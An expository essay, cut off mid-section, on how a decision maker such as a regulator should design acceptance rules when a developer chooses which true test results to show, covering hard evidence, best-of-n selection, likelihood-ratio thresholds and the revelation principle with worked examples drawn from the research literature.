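# How to design rules for accepting systems when developers choose which evidence to show

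## The decision problem: true evidence, selectively shown

Selective disclosure means showing some of the true evidence one has and withholding the rest. It causes trouble when one party must accept or reject something and another party, who wants it accepted, holds the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) describes a firm that commissions several studies of an infrastructure project and passes on whichever findings it likes to the regulator, and a drug company that leaves some of its trials out of an application for approval. A company that publishes only the better benchmark scores of its AI system is in much the same position. None of these companies needs to lie, but the decision-maker still has to work out what to conclude from true evidence selected by an interested party.

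Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) gives a compact account of the yes-or-no case, and computer scientists have since studied how to compute the best rule.

### Players, moves and errors

The decision maker is the party that accepts or rejects a system, such as a regulator, a buyer or a review board. The developer holds the evidence and wants the system accepted regardless of its quality. (Most papers call the decision maker the principal or receiver, and the developer the agent or sender.) A developer's type is what it privately knows, which may be the test results in its files or the true quality of its system. The developer has hard evidence, which means it can withhold a result but cannot fake one. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, make the same assumption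 and mention digital signatures as one way to secure it in practice. They also point out that even if every result is authentic, a decision maker who does not know how many results exist cannot tell whether she has received all of them.

Play runs in four steps.

1. The decision maker announces an acceptance rule, which assigns to every possible report acceptance, rejection or a probability of acceptance.
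2. The tests come out one way or another, and only the developer sees the results.
3. The developer chooses its report, the part of its evidence that it shows.
4. The decision maker applies her rule.

This order assumes that the decision maker can commit to the rule, keeping to it even where she would later prefer another decision, although in some problems she would do equally well without that power. The developer knows the rule when it chooses, so it makes the report with the best chance of acceptance among those available to it. Let a(r) be the probability of acceptance after report r. A developer of type t is then accepted with probability A(t), the largest a(r) among the reports it can make. The decision maker cares about A, which she influences through her choice of a.

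The decision maker can err by accepting a system she should reject or by rejecting one she should accept. For a type that deserves acceptance, the probability of error is 1 − A(t), and for any other type it is A(t). Glazer and Rubinstein weight each error by how common the type is and, if needed, by how serious the error is. They call a rule optimal when it minimises the weighted sum, which does not include the developer's welfare. Zhang and colleagues also consider a decision maker who sets targets, such as accepting at least 90% of good candidates and at most 10% of bad ones. With targets, she does not have to specify how common good candidates are, but she may need a randomised rule. Both papers prove that if she instead minimises the weighted sum, some rule without randomness is optimal.

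### Why true evidence can mislead

Glazer and Rubinstein imagine an election with ten voters and two candidates. Someone who knows all ten voters' views tells a listener the names of three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, she will take the three as representative and conclude that A is probably ahead. If the speaker is trying to convince her that A will win, the same true statement is a weak argument, because she will suspect that he looked for three supporters to name.

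Suppose that either seven or four of ten voters support candidate A. Three voters drawn at random all support A with probability 35/120 in the first case and 4/120 in the second, so this outcome is almost nine times as probable when A is ahead. That multiple is called a likelihood ratio. For a test result, it is the probability of getting the result from a good system divided by the probability of getting it from a bad one. A partisan with the full list of voters can name three supporters in either case, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, and a listener who knows how he chose the names learns nothing from it.

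Selective reporting can distort inference even when the person reporting has no motive to mislead. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of a fair die. The person who rolls it truthfully announces either that the outcome is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, and tosses a coin to choose between the two statements when the outcome is 3 or 4. A listener who hears the first statement and only rules out 5 and 6 will give 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because half of all 3s lead to the other announcement. The listener went wrong by ignoring how the announcement was chosen.

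Simply ruling out the outcomes that a statement excludes is safe if the statement was equally likely to be made under each outcome it allows. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that it holds rather infrequently. A developer who wants acceptance has an incentive to violate it. If two passes count for more than one, a developer with two will show both, while a developer with a pass and a fail will show only the pass. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives the example of job applicants leaving out their rejection letters.

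### Five types of developer

A small example shows what the decision maker can and cannot achieve. It has five types of developer, defined by the test results they hold, and any developer may hide any of its results.

| Type | Evidence held | Reports it can make | Net value of accepting the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | two passes | two passes; one pass; nothing | +4 |
| P | one pass | one pass; nothing | +6 |
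| PF | one pass, one fail | pass and fail; one pass; one fail; nothing | −7 |
| F | one fail | one fail; nothing | −5 |
| N | no results | nothing | −2 |

Each value is the total for a type of system: how common the type is, multiplied by the value of accepting one such system. P can therefore have a higher value than PP just because it is more common, even if each PP system is better.

The third column gives the imitation relation, which lists the other types that each type can pass for. PP can pass for P or N. PF can pass for P, F or N, much like a professor in Hart and colleagues' paper who has one acceptance letter and one rejection letter and can show the dean either, both or neither. P and F can each pass for N, and N can pass only for itself. The relation is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. This is always true when developers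 can hide any results they like, because a developer who could hide some results and then hide more could also hide them all at once.

If the decision maker could see every file, she would accept PP and P and get 10. She can't, and if she accepts everyone who shows a pass, PF also qualifies by hiding its failed test, so she gets 4 + 6 − 7 = 3. If she requires two passes, only PP qualifies, so she gets 4 and turns away all of P, the most valuable of the five groups.

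Even a cleverer rule can't recover any of what she loses. We can check this by listing the combinations of groups that a rule can accept. Five groups make 32 combinations, but a rule can produce only nine of them, because whenever she accepts one group's evidence, she also accepts every group that can imitate it. Accepting an empty report lets everybody in. Accepting a single pass lets in PP, P and PF, and accepting a single fail lets in F and PF.

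| Groups accepted | Reports she accepts | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| PP | two passes | +4 |
| PP, P, PF | anything with a pass | +3 |
| none | none | 0 |
| PP, P, PF, F | anything with a result | −2 |
| PP, PF | two passes; a pass with a fail | −3 |
| all five | anything, including nothing | −4 |
| PF | a pass with a fail | −7 |
| PP, PF, F | two passes; anything with a fail | −8 |
| PF, F | anything with a fail | −12 |

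The combination she wants, PP and P without the rest, is missing from the table, and 4 is the best of what remains.

Lotteries do not help either. Let x be the probability with which P wins acceptance and y the probability for PF. PF can make every report that P can, so y is at least x. Relative to the ideal of 10, her loss from these two groups alone is 6(1 − x) + 7y, which is at least 6(1 − x) + 7x, or 6 + x. The loss is therefore at least 6, and asking for two passes achieves this minimum. Glazer and Rubinstein use the same reasoning in general form. If some undeserving type can match every statement that a deserving type can make, the error probabilities of the types involved must add up to at least one, and the decision maker can choose only how to distribute the errors among those types.

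Here she chooses to make her errors on P, because wrongly rejecting P loses 6 and wrongly accepting PF loses 7. The stricter rule is better only because of these values. If PF did damage of 5 instead of 7, accepting any pass would yield 5 and beat the stricter rule.

P has no failed test, but it cannot prove that. Glazer and Rubinstein deliberately build this limit into their model, in which being able to make one statement does not let a speaker prove that he could not have made another. A register of every test started would separate P from PF. Without one, a single pass could come from either group, and the two groups together are worth −1.

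Asking for two passes is also a truthful rule, meaning that no developer gains by presenting itself as another type. When the imitation relation is transitive, we can search only truthful rules, because by the revelation principle the best of them does as well as any rule. Listing the rules becomes impractical when there are many types, so Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, compute a minimum cut instead. A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates a network's source from its sink. They show that without transitivity the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows of an algorithm that is fast on all large instances, or expects to find one.

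### Mere talk and forged evidence

If the developers had no documents and could only make claims, every type would claim two passes. The decision maker could then only accept all five groups, for a payoff of −4, or reject all five, for 0. Zhang and colleagues call the problem hopeless when any type can report being any other type. In this example, hard evidence is therefore worth 4 to her if developers can hide it, and would be worth 10 if they could not.

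Adding talk to the hard evidence would not raise the 4. Hart and colleagues explain that all types want the same thing, so all would send whichever message brought the highest reward. Talk can become useful when the decision maker can check part of it. In an earlier model that Glazer and Rubinstein compare with their own, the speaker makes a claim and the listener then demands proof of one part of it, which she may pick at random. Because the speaker cannot tell which part he will have to prove, his claim carries information beyond the part she verifies. In the present problem, the developer alone decides what evidence to bring, so the decision maker cannot choose what he must prove.

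Forged evidence calls for different rules. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a regulator who tests cars for emissions while the manufacturer can install a device that lowers them during the test. Falsifying costs more the further the pretended state is from the true one. The regulator's best test applies a stricter standard than the one she cares about. Manufacturers of cars that comply by a small margin then cheat to meet the stricter standard, and she wants them to, because bad cars would need more falsification to meet it. If cheating is expensive enough, she accepts every good car and no bad one. At lower costs, she has to approve some bad cars with positive probability to give their manufacturers a reason not to cheat.

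Neither feature appears in the five-type example, where the best rule is truthful and involves no randomness. Developers in that example can hide results freely but cannot invent them. If they could also invent results freely and without any risk of detection, F could produce two passes as easily as PP, and the decision maker would be back at 0. The example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can forge results. Where that assumption is doubtful, requiring more passes may only lead developers to forge more of them.

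### When the sender commits: Bayesian persuasion

The acceptance problem is easy to confuse with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender makes the binding promise. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge wants to convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, chooses an investigation in advance and must report its full outcome. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, knowing that half of those she convicts are innocent, because the odds of guilt just meet her threshold.

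The judge gains nothing from the evidence, because she decides correctly in 70% of cases, the same as if she acquitted everyone without hearing any. If she instead moved first and announced that she would convict only on proof that leaves no doubt, the prosecutor's best reply would be an investigation that identifies every guilty defendant and no innocent ones. He would then win 30% of his cases, and she would never be wrong.

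Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between the two models, since in theirs the recipient of the evidence commits. They add that the senders' interests differ. A sender in Bayesian persuasion wants as many acceptances as possible across good and bad cases, and he gets them by mixing the two. In the acceptance problem, each developer represents only itself, and good developers want to be distinguished from bad ones. The sender in Bayesian persuasion also cannot conceal a result once he has it, whereas a developer can influence the decision only by concealing results.

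In a laboratory study, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (*Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 2019) varied how firmly senders could commit and whether they could misreport information or only conceal it. Firmer commitment led senders to convey more information when they could misreport it but, as the theory predicts, less when they could only conceal it. So when developers can conceal evidence but not falsify it, a binding promise from the developer is no substitute for one from the decision maker, and may leave her worse informed.

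Newer work shows that a sender can sometimes do as well without committing in advance. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which an informed sender limited to verifiable messages reaches the outcome she would have chosen with full commitment. Arieli and Stewart let the sender run experiments in private and disclose only the outcomes she likes. She still does as well as if she had committed, provided she can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response harsh enough to deter deviations. In both papers, the receiver announces no rule beforehand and only reacts to what the sender shows.

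## A developer who shows the best few results out of many

The developers in the five-type example had at most two results and could show both. A developer with fifty results usually can't show them all, because the decision maker doesn't have time to read them. Zhang and colleagues start with a head of department who must decide whether to interview a job candidate and can read exactly three of the candidate's papers. A faculty member who knows all of the candidate's work and wants the interview to happen picks the best three for her. She knows he does this, so she has to decide how good three hand-picked papers must be to justify an interview.

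Test runs raise the same problem. Suppose a developer has run its system n times, and the decision maker will read the records of m runs that the developer selects. If m is smaller than n, even an honest developer has to omit some results. In each run, a good system produces result x with probability g(x), and a bad system does so with probability b(x). The runs are independent, and both sides know n. The decision maker announces which sets of m results she will accept, and the developer searches its n results for such a set.

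### One result out of fifty

Suppose n = 50, m = 1, and each run ends in a pass or a fail. The obvious rule is to accept a system if its developer shows a pass, which the developer can do unless all 50 runs failed. If the system passes each run with probability p, the decision maker therefore accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^50.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples, one in which the developer's search helps the decision maker and one in which it hurts her. In the first, the tasks are hard, and a good system passes 5% of them and a bad one 0.5%. The search helps because it finds a rare pass if there is one among the 50 runs. The decision maker accepts good systems with probability 1 − 0.95^50, about 0.92, and bad ones with probability 1 − 0.995^50, about 0.22. If she had drawn one run at random, she would have seen a fail 95% of the time even from a good system.

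In the second example, a good system passes 95% of the tasks and a bad one 5%. A single random run would now distinguish them quite well, but a run chosen by the developer from fifty attempts provides almost no evidence, because a bad system has a 92% chance of passing at least once and a good system is practically certain to.

The decision maker can undo much of the damage by adding a requirement unrelated to quality. The head of department could require the 42nd letter of the paper to be a vowel. For test runs, the decision maker could count only passes from runs whose random identification number ends in 00 to 04, as one run in twenty does. A good system then produces a qualifying pass in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of its runs and a bad one in 0.25%. With fifty runs, she accepts about 91% of good systems (the paper gives 0.92) and 12% of bad ones.

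| Pass rates (good, bad) | One random run | Developer's choice from 50 | Developer's choice, with the 1-in-20 requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0.5% | accepts 5% of good, 0.5% of bad | 92%, 22% | 12%, 1% |
| 95%, 5% | 95%, 5% | almost 100%, 92% | 91%, 12% |

The requirement backfires on the hard tasks because passes are already rare. On the easy ones it works as a crude form of random sampling for a decision maker who has no access to the developer's files, though real random sampling is still better. If the runs are numbered from 1 to 50 and the developer must hand over whichever one the decision maker names, she should pick a number at random and ask for that run instead.

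If candidates knew about the vowel requirement in advance, they could write their papers to fit it, so Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the requirement close to the decision.

### The likelihood-ratio threshold

When each result is a pass or a fail, the decision maker should clearly ask for passes. When results can take more than two values, the decision maker must rank them. For m = 1, the right ranking is by likelihood ratio, g(x)/b(x), and every optimal rule accepts results above some threshold ratio and rejects those below it.

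To see why, let S be the set of results that she accepts, and let g(S) and b(S) be the probabilities that a single run of a good or a bad system lands in S. A developer succeeds if at least one of its n runs does, so her acceptance probabilities for good and bad systems are

p_g = 1 − (1 − g(S))^n and p_b = 1 − (1 − b(S))^n.

If S contains a result x₁ with a lower likelihood ratio than some result x₂ outside S, she can improve the rule by exchanging x₁ for x₂.

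1. She takes a small group of results around x₁ and another around x₂, sized so that good systems produce both equally often, say in 1% of runs.
2. Because the ratio is higher around x₂, bad systems produce the second group less often than the first, say in 0.1% of runs against 0.5%.
3. She removes the first group from S and adds the second. This leaves g(S) and p_g as they were, but b(S) falls, and p_b falls with it.

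A rule that allows such an exchange can't be optimal. The proof requires results that can be divided finely enough for the two groups to match, and an irrelevant feature such as the identification number makes this possible. The proof does not depend on n, so the ranking of results is the same for two runs as for two thousand, and only the threshold changes. To accept 95% of good systems, she needs g(S) to be about 0.058 when n = 50 and about 0.003 when n = 1,000.

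As n grows, she can insist on rarer and rarer results, and in the limit her success depends on a single number. Let r now stand for the largest likelihood ratio that any result has. She picks a small set S of results whose ratios are all practically r, which makes b(S) equal to g(S)/r, and she shrinks the set as n grows so that g(S) = c/n for some constant c. Then 1 − p_g = (1 − c/n)^n, which approaches e^(−c), while 1 − p_b = (1 − c/(rn))^n approaches e^(−c/r). The first limit is the second raised to the power r, which gives

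p_g + (1 − p_b)^r = 1.

No rule beats this, because b(S) can't be smaller than g(S)/r for any set S. If she wants to accept 95% of good systems, she must also accept 78% of bad ones when r = 2, 26% when r = 10 and 3% when r = 100. If good systems can produce some result that bad ones never can, r is infinite and she can avoid both errors.

Zhang and colleagues point out that statisticians usually measure how easily two distributions can be told apart by their overall difference. Here only the most favourable result counts, so a developer whose system rarely fails can hardly prove it by showing a hand-picked success. Suppose a good system passes 99% of its runs and a bad one 50%. A fail is fifty times as probable from the bad system and would be very informative, but the developer will never show one. A pass is only about twice as probable from the good system, so with many runs to choose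 from, r is about 2 and she ends up with the 78%.

### Scores with noise

Many tests produce a score rather than a pass or a fail. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) treat each score as the system's true quality plus random noise. They show that the highest of n scores tells a decision maker more than a single random score if the noise follows a normal distribution, but less if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail.

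Suppose a good system is better than a bad one by one standard deviation of the noise, and the decision maker sets her cutoff to accept 95% of good systems. With normal noise, she accepts 74% of bad systems if she sees one random score and 22% if she sees the best of fifty. With exponential noise, seeing the best of fifty instead of one random score raises the share of bad systems she accepts from 35% to 66%.

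Choosing the best score raises it for good and bad systems alike, and a decision maker who knows n, the number of scores, can allow for that. But she can't remove the part of the best score that is due to luck. With normal noise, the best of fifty scores varies less than half as much as a single score, while with exponential noise it varies about 27% more. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of n scores adds log n to the noise and leaves its spread unchanged, so she can subtract log n and learn exactly as much as she would from a single score. In general, if F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, selection helps when log(−log F) is concave and hurts when it is convex.

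These results agree with the limit formula. Under normal noise, the likelihood ratio rises without bound as scores get higher, so r is infinite and one score from a large enough pool is enough to decide whether to accept the system. Under exponential noise with a gap of d standard deviations, the ratio never exceeds e^d. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the best score then behaves in the limit like a single score with Gumbel noise. Calculating p_g and p_b for this case gives the same formula with r = e^d.

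They also find that when the noise is normally distributed and the developer can easily do extra runs, a decision maker does better with one score the developer has picked from a large pool than with any number of random scores, once she counts the time it takes to read them. She may even want to commit to reading only one score, because otherwise the developer would send them all and she would have to read them. Some examiners already work this way. Candidates for teaching posts in France, for example, draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer.

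However, the advice depends on the extreme upper tail of the noise, which is the hardest part to measure. If the pool is very large and the noise has even a slightly thinner tail than the exponential, the conclusion reverses and the decision maker gets full information. A decision maker who isn't sure about the tail has little reason to trust a single best score.

### Showing several results

If the developer shows all its results, so that m = n, the decision maker multiplies their likelihood ratios and accepts when the product is high enough. The same rule does not always work when m is between 1 and n and the developer shows its m best results. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which each run gives 0, 1 or 2.

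| Result | Good system | Bad system | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The developer has three results and shows two. If the decision maker never wants to reject a good system, her best rule is to accept two 1s or two 2s and reject a 1 with a 2. Good systems never produce a 0, so at least two of a good system's three results must match. She has to accept both matching pairs because a good system might produce three 1s or three 2s. Accepting a 1 with a 2 would let in no more good systems, but it would let in some bad ones, such as a system with results of 0, 1 and 2.

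| Pairs she accepts | Good systems accepted | Bad systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 and 2; 1 and 2 | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 and 2; 1 and 1 | 100% | 5.6% |
| all three pairs | 100% | 10.4% |

The mixed pair has a product of 9 and the pair of 1s has a product of 1, so a decision maker who goes by the product would choose the second row over the third, although the third is better on both counts. Ranking single results doesn't work either, because under the best rule a developer with 1, 2, 2 has to show the 2s, while a developer with 1, 1, 2 has to show the 1s. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether optimal rules for such cases have another simple structure and whether anyone can compute them quickly.

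For large n, they do offer a simple rule that works reasonably well. The decision maker picks a set S of results with ratios close to r and accepts only if all m results shown belong to it. She makes S just large enough that a good developer expects to have m√r results in it, which means that a bad one expects m/√r. With r = 10 and m = 3, those numbers are about 9.5 and 0.95, so a good developer will usually find its three and a bad one usually won't. The probability of either error is at most

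exp(−½(1 − r^(−1/2))² m).

For r = 10, this bound is 0.50 when m = 3, which is too weak to help the head of department with her three papers. It drops to 0.10 when m = 10 and below 0.01 when m = 20. But the bound is very cautious. When n is large, the number of results in S follows a Poisson distribution, so we can calculate the errors directly. With r = 10 and m = 3, she accepts about 7% of bad systems and rejects 0.4% of good ones. With only one hand-picked result, she would have to accept 26% of bad systems to accept 95% of good ones, so reading three is well worth her time.

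### Several kinds of bad system

So far, all bad systems have been bad in the same way. Suppose instead that a developer is selling an alarm that ought to sound in half of its test scenarios, and that each record shows only whether it sounded. One kind of bad alarm sounds 99% of the time and another kind 1% of the time. The developer has ten records and shows two. (The numbers are those of an example by Zhang and colleagues.)

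The decision maker should ask for one record in which the alarm sounded and one in which it stayed silent. If she asks for two in which it sounded, the first kind of bad alarm will almost certainly be accepted, and if she asks for two in which it stayed silent, the second kind will. With one of each, a good alarm is rejected only if it sounded in all ten of its records or in none, which happens about 0.2% of the time, and each kind of bad alarm is accepted less than 10% of the time. She has to judge the two records together, because neither is strong evidence on its own.

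With only one record, she couldn't reliably tell a good alarm from a bad one. In the extreme case, one kind of bad alarm always sounds and the other never does. Whichever sort of record she favours, one of the bad alarms produces it at least as often as the good alarm does. If she faces that bad alarm and the good one in equal numbers, she can't do better than chance.

More generally, a decision maker may want evidence that rules out every kind of bad system on a list. One result may rule out several kinds, and the developer must find m results that together rule out all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that even deciding whether the developer has an acceptable report can be NP-hard. A good developer might therefore have a convincing set of results and fail to find it. Small cases are manageable, since a computer can try all 19,600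 ways to choose three results out of fifty, but there are more than ten billion ways to choose ten.

The decision maker's task is easier when m = 1, even with several kinds of good and bad system. Suppose results fall into a limited number of categories, and she can accept any fraction of the results in each category by using an irrelevant feature to choose among them. A target such as accepting at least 90% of one kind of good system then requires g(S) to be at least 1 − 0.1^(1/n). Since g(S) is a weighted sum of the fractions she chooses, every target is a linear condition on those fractions. Standard linear programming software can quickly find a rule that meets all the targets or show that none exists.

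### When a lottery helps

A decision maker who maximises expected value doesn't need a lottery. If her rule accepts each report R with probability a(R), she could get the same probabilities by drawing a number q uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and accepting every report with a(R) of at least q. Whatever q is, the developer can't do better than submit the report with the highest a(R), so it makes the same choice as before. Her lottery is therefore an average over rules without randomness, and one of those rules must do at least as well as the average.

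Averages aren't enough when she has targets for both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single run, in which a good system scores 1 or 0 with equal probability and a bad one always scores 0. She wants to accept at least 75% of good systems and at most 50% of bad ones. If she accepts only systems that score 1, she accepts half of the good ones and none of the bad, and if she accepts both scores, she accepts every system. The only way to meet both targets is to accept every system that scores 1 and toss a coin for each one that scores 0.

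Instead of flipping a coin, she could use an irrelevant feature, for example by accepting a 0 only if the run's identification number is even. Anyone can check such a rule, and it involves no random draw that someone could tamper with after the report arrives. But a developer with several runs would look for one with an even number, so the requirement would have to be stricter. If results take discrete values and no irrelevant feature divides them further, just deciding whether a rule without randomness can meet both targets is NP-hard, even for a single run.

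### When every run leaves an entry

The developer's advantage shrinks if the decision maker can process a short entry for every run, because a missing result then leaves a visible gap. *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) studies a model that covers this case. The developer turns each result into a signal from a fixed list of those allowed for that result. A blank can be one of the signals, so the developer can hide what happened in a run but not that the run took place.

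For any set A of signals, the decision maker can compare how often good and bad developers get a result that they can turn into a signal in A. Let ε be the largest margin in favour of good developers for any set. If ε is zero, a bad developer can imitate a good one perfectly, however many runs there are. Otherwise, the decision maker counts the signals in the set with margin ε and accepts if their share is at most ε/2 below the share expected from a good developer. To keep the probability of each error below δ, she needs 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² runs. In the worst case, no rule works with substantially fewer.

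In the reliability example, with pass rates of 99% and 50%, a developer that can only hide results does best by showing every pass. With a margin ε of 0.49, 25 runs are enough to keep both errors below 5%. A decision maker who saw one selected pass from a long list had to accept 78% of the same bad systems. She does much better here because hidden failures count against the developer.

When there are several kinds of bad system, a good developer may have to prove different things at different times. In the paper's example, an applied researcher can send each idea to only one conference. To show that she isn't a theorist, she must send more than 60% of her ideas to an applied conference, and to show that she isn't a weaker applied researcher, she must send more than 50% to a theoretical one. She can't do both in the same year, so she alternates. In general, the number of runs that Zhang and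 colleagues require grows roughly in proportion to the number of bad kinds. If developers can only hide results, one way of reporting works against every bad kind, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of bad kinds.

### Unknown numbers of runs and dependent results

All these rules assume that the decision maker knows how many runs there were. Knowing this matters a lot in the earlier example of hard tasks, where the pass rates are 5% and 0.5% and she accepts any developer that shows one pass.

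| Number of runs | Good systems accepted | Bad systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The rule works best when the developer makes almost exactly fifty runs. If the developer secretly made 500, the decision maker accepts 92% of bad systems while believing that she accepts 22%. The irrelevant requirement does not protect her. On the easy tasks, it limits the share of bad systems she accepts to 12% with fifty runs, but with 1,000 runs she again accepts 92%. Developers of bad systems also have the most to gain from extra runs. This is why people argue for registering drug trials before they start, and why they worry about AI companies that enter many versions of a model in a public ranking and publish only the best.

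Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, prove a more general version of this rise and fall. If there are finitely many possible results and every type of sender can produce each of them, the evidence shown may at first become more informative as n grows, but its value must eventually fall to zero. They also tested the theory in a laboratory, where senders had up to fifty pieces of evidence and could show one or three of them to a receiver who knew how many the sender had. As the pool grew, senders showed more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical, though not sceptical enough.

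So people who are told n may still not allow for it correctly, which is an argument for fixing the rule in advance. Forcing developers to show exactly m results would not help much. Farina and colleagues found that senders hardly ever left a slot empty when the pool was large, because they had enough favourable evidence to fill them all.

A decision maker who doesn't know n, the number of runs, can be misled even if the developer may show as many results as it likes. Suppose good systems pass 80% of their runs and bad ones pass 40%. A developer with a good system and 100 runs has 80 passes and 20 fails. A developer with a bad system and 200 runs has 80 passes and 120 fails, and can submit the same results by deleting 100 of the fails. If the decision maker knew the second developer had made 200 runs, she would notice that 100 were missing.

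Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, analyses this kind of imitation for very large data sets. Senders have more room to imitate when the receiver is less certain about how much data they have, and she learns the truth as that uncertainty disappears. Her uncertainty helps bad senders with a lot of data and hurts good senders with little data, whom she still suspects even though they disclose everything. For noisy scores, Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about n does not undo the benefits of selection, but that larger uncertainty tends to harm the decision maker.

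Independence is also a strong assumption, since runs on similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the fifty runs consist of five groups of ten, and all runs in a group have the same outcome. The developer then has only five independent chances, so dependence has the same effect as a smaller n. This hurts the decision maker on the hard tasks, where she accepts 23% of good systems instead of 92%. It helps her on the easy tasks, where she accepts 23% of bad systems instead of 92% and still accepts practically all the good ones.

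Dependence is more clearly a problem when she reads several results. Three passes from the same group are worth no more than one, so if she multiplies their likelihood ratios, she counts the same success three times. A developer that understands this will look for its three passes in whichever group went well. She can prevent this by requiring each result to come from a different group, if she knows enough about the tests to identify the groups.

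## A developer who leaves out failed tests: when honest disclosure costs nothing

A developer will leave out a failed test if that improves its chances of acceptance. The decision maker could use a truthful rule, under which developers are asked for their complete files and have no reason to leave anything out. If she limits herself to truthful rules, she gives up every rule that works only because developers hide or embellish their results. Whether she loses anything by this depends on which developers can imitate which others, and the revelation principle gives the conditions under which she loses nothing.

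### The ordinary principle and its proof

Economists first proved the revelation principle for situations in which anyone can claim anything, such as an auction in which a bidder may name any value. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare trace it to papers from 1977 onwards and explain why it is useful. Someone who can commit to any procedure has an enormous number to search through, but whatever she can achieve with one of them, she can also achieve by asking people for their types and giving them no reason to lie.

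To prove this, take any rule and let r(t) be the best report for a developer of type t. Under a new rule, the decision maker asks each developer for its type and, if the answer is t, makes the decision she would have made after report r(t) under the old rule. A developer of type t that claims to be type u gets the decision that r(u) would have led to. But it could have sent r(u) under the old rule, and r(t) was at least as good for it. So it gains nothing by lying, and every type gets the same decision as before.

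The weak point is the claim that type t could have sent r(u). This is always true in an auction, but a developer with hard evidence may be unable to send r(u), because it can't show a passing result it doesn't have.

### When each type can imitate only some others

In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) worked out when the revelation principle still holds if people's possible messages depend on their true type. Their nested range condition requires imitation to be transitive, meaning that if type t can pass for type u, then t can also pass for every type that u can pass for. Users of an online marketplace who can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier, meet the condition. Someone who arrived at nine can pass for someone who arrived at ten, who can pass for someone who arrived at eleven, and the nine o'clock user can also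 claim eleven directly.

To prove that transitivity is enough, assume that every type can present itself truthfully. Let a(u) be the probability that a developer presenting itself as type u is accepted, and let r(t) now be the type with the highest a(u) among those that t can present itself as.

1. The decision maker replaces the old rule a with a new rule a′, in which a′(t) = a(r(t)).
2. Suppose that t can pass for u. Since u can pass for r(u), transitivity implies that t can pass for r(u) too.
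3. Under the old rule, t could therefore have had acceptance probability a(r(u)). It chose r(t), so a(r(t)) is at least as large as a(r(u)).
4. By the definition of the new rule, a′(t) is then at least as large as a′(u), so t gains nothing by passing for u.
5. Each type that reports honestly under the new rule has the same chance of acceptance as before, so the decision maker makes the same errors with the same probabilities.

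Only step 2 uses transitivity. The inequality in step 4 also describes every truthful rule. Without lotteries, a rule is truthful exactly when she accepts every type that can imitate a type she accepts.

Transitivity of the imitation relation is necessary as well as sufficient for truthful rules to achieve every goal that a decision maker could achieve with any rule. Zhang and colleagues credit this result to Kephart and Conitzer (2016), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs*. When the relation is not transitive, there is at least one goal that she can achieve only with an untruthful rule, but a truthful rule may still be good enough for the goal she actually has.

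### Complete files in the five-type example

The principle applies to the five-type example, where the imitation relation is transitive because developers can hide any results they like.

Suppose the decision maker accepts a developer only if it shows exactly one pass and nothing else. PP then hides one of its passes and PF hides its fail, so she accepts PP, P and PF, for a net value of 3. To make the rule truthful, she gives each complete file the decision its developer would have obtained under the first rule by choosing what to show. She now accepts two passes, a single pass, or a pass with a fail. PF can show its failed test and still be accepted, and she accepts the same three groups for the same value of 3.

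Asking for all the test results therefore makes the decision neither better nor worse. PF is still accepted, but now it discloses its fail. The decision maker learns which accepted systems have failed a test, and she might want to watch those more closely. But if developers expect this, disclosing a fail puts them at a disadvantage, and PF will go back to hiding it.

Even without such a penalty, PF discloses its fail only because it is indifferent between showing and hiding it. Under the best rule, which requires two passes, the decision maker rejects PF either way. Zhang and colleagues follow the usual convention that a developer with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth. A company whose customers might hear about the failed test would probably hide it. That wouldn't change the decisions in this example, since PF can't produce a second pass, but the decision maker could no longer count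 on receiving complete files.

### Test settings that lift a system by one grade

The principle fails when developers can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Suppose a test sorts systems into grades 1, 2 and 3, and the developer chooses some of its settings, such as how many attempts the system gets at each task. Favourable settings raise the measured grade by one but never by two. The decision maker wants to accept systems whose true grade is 2 or 3.

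| True grade | Measured grades the developer can obtain | Net value of accepting the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | +6 |
| 3 | 3 | +2 |

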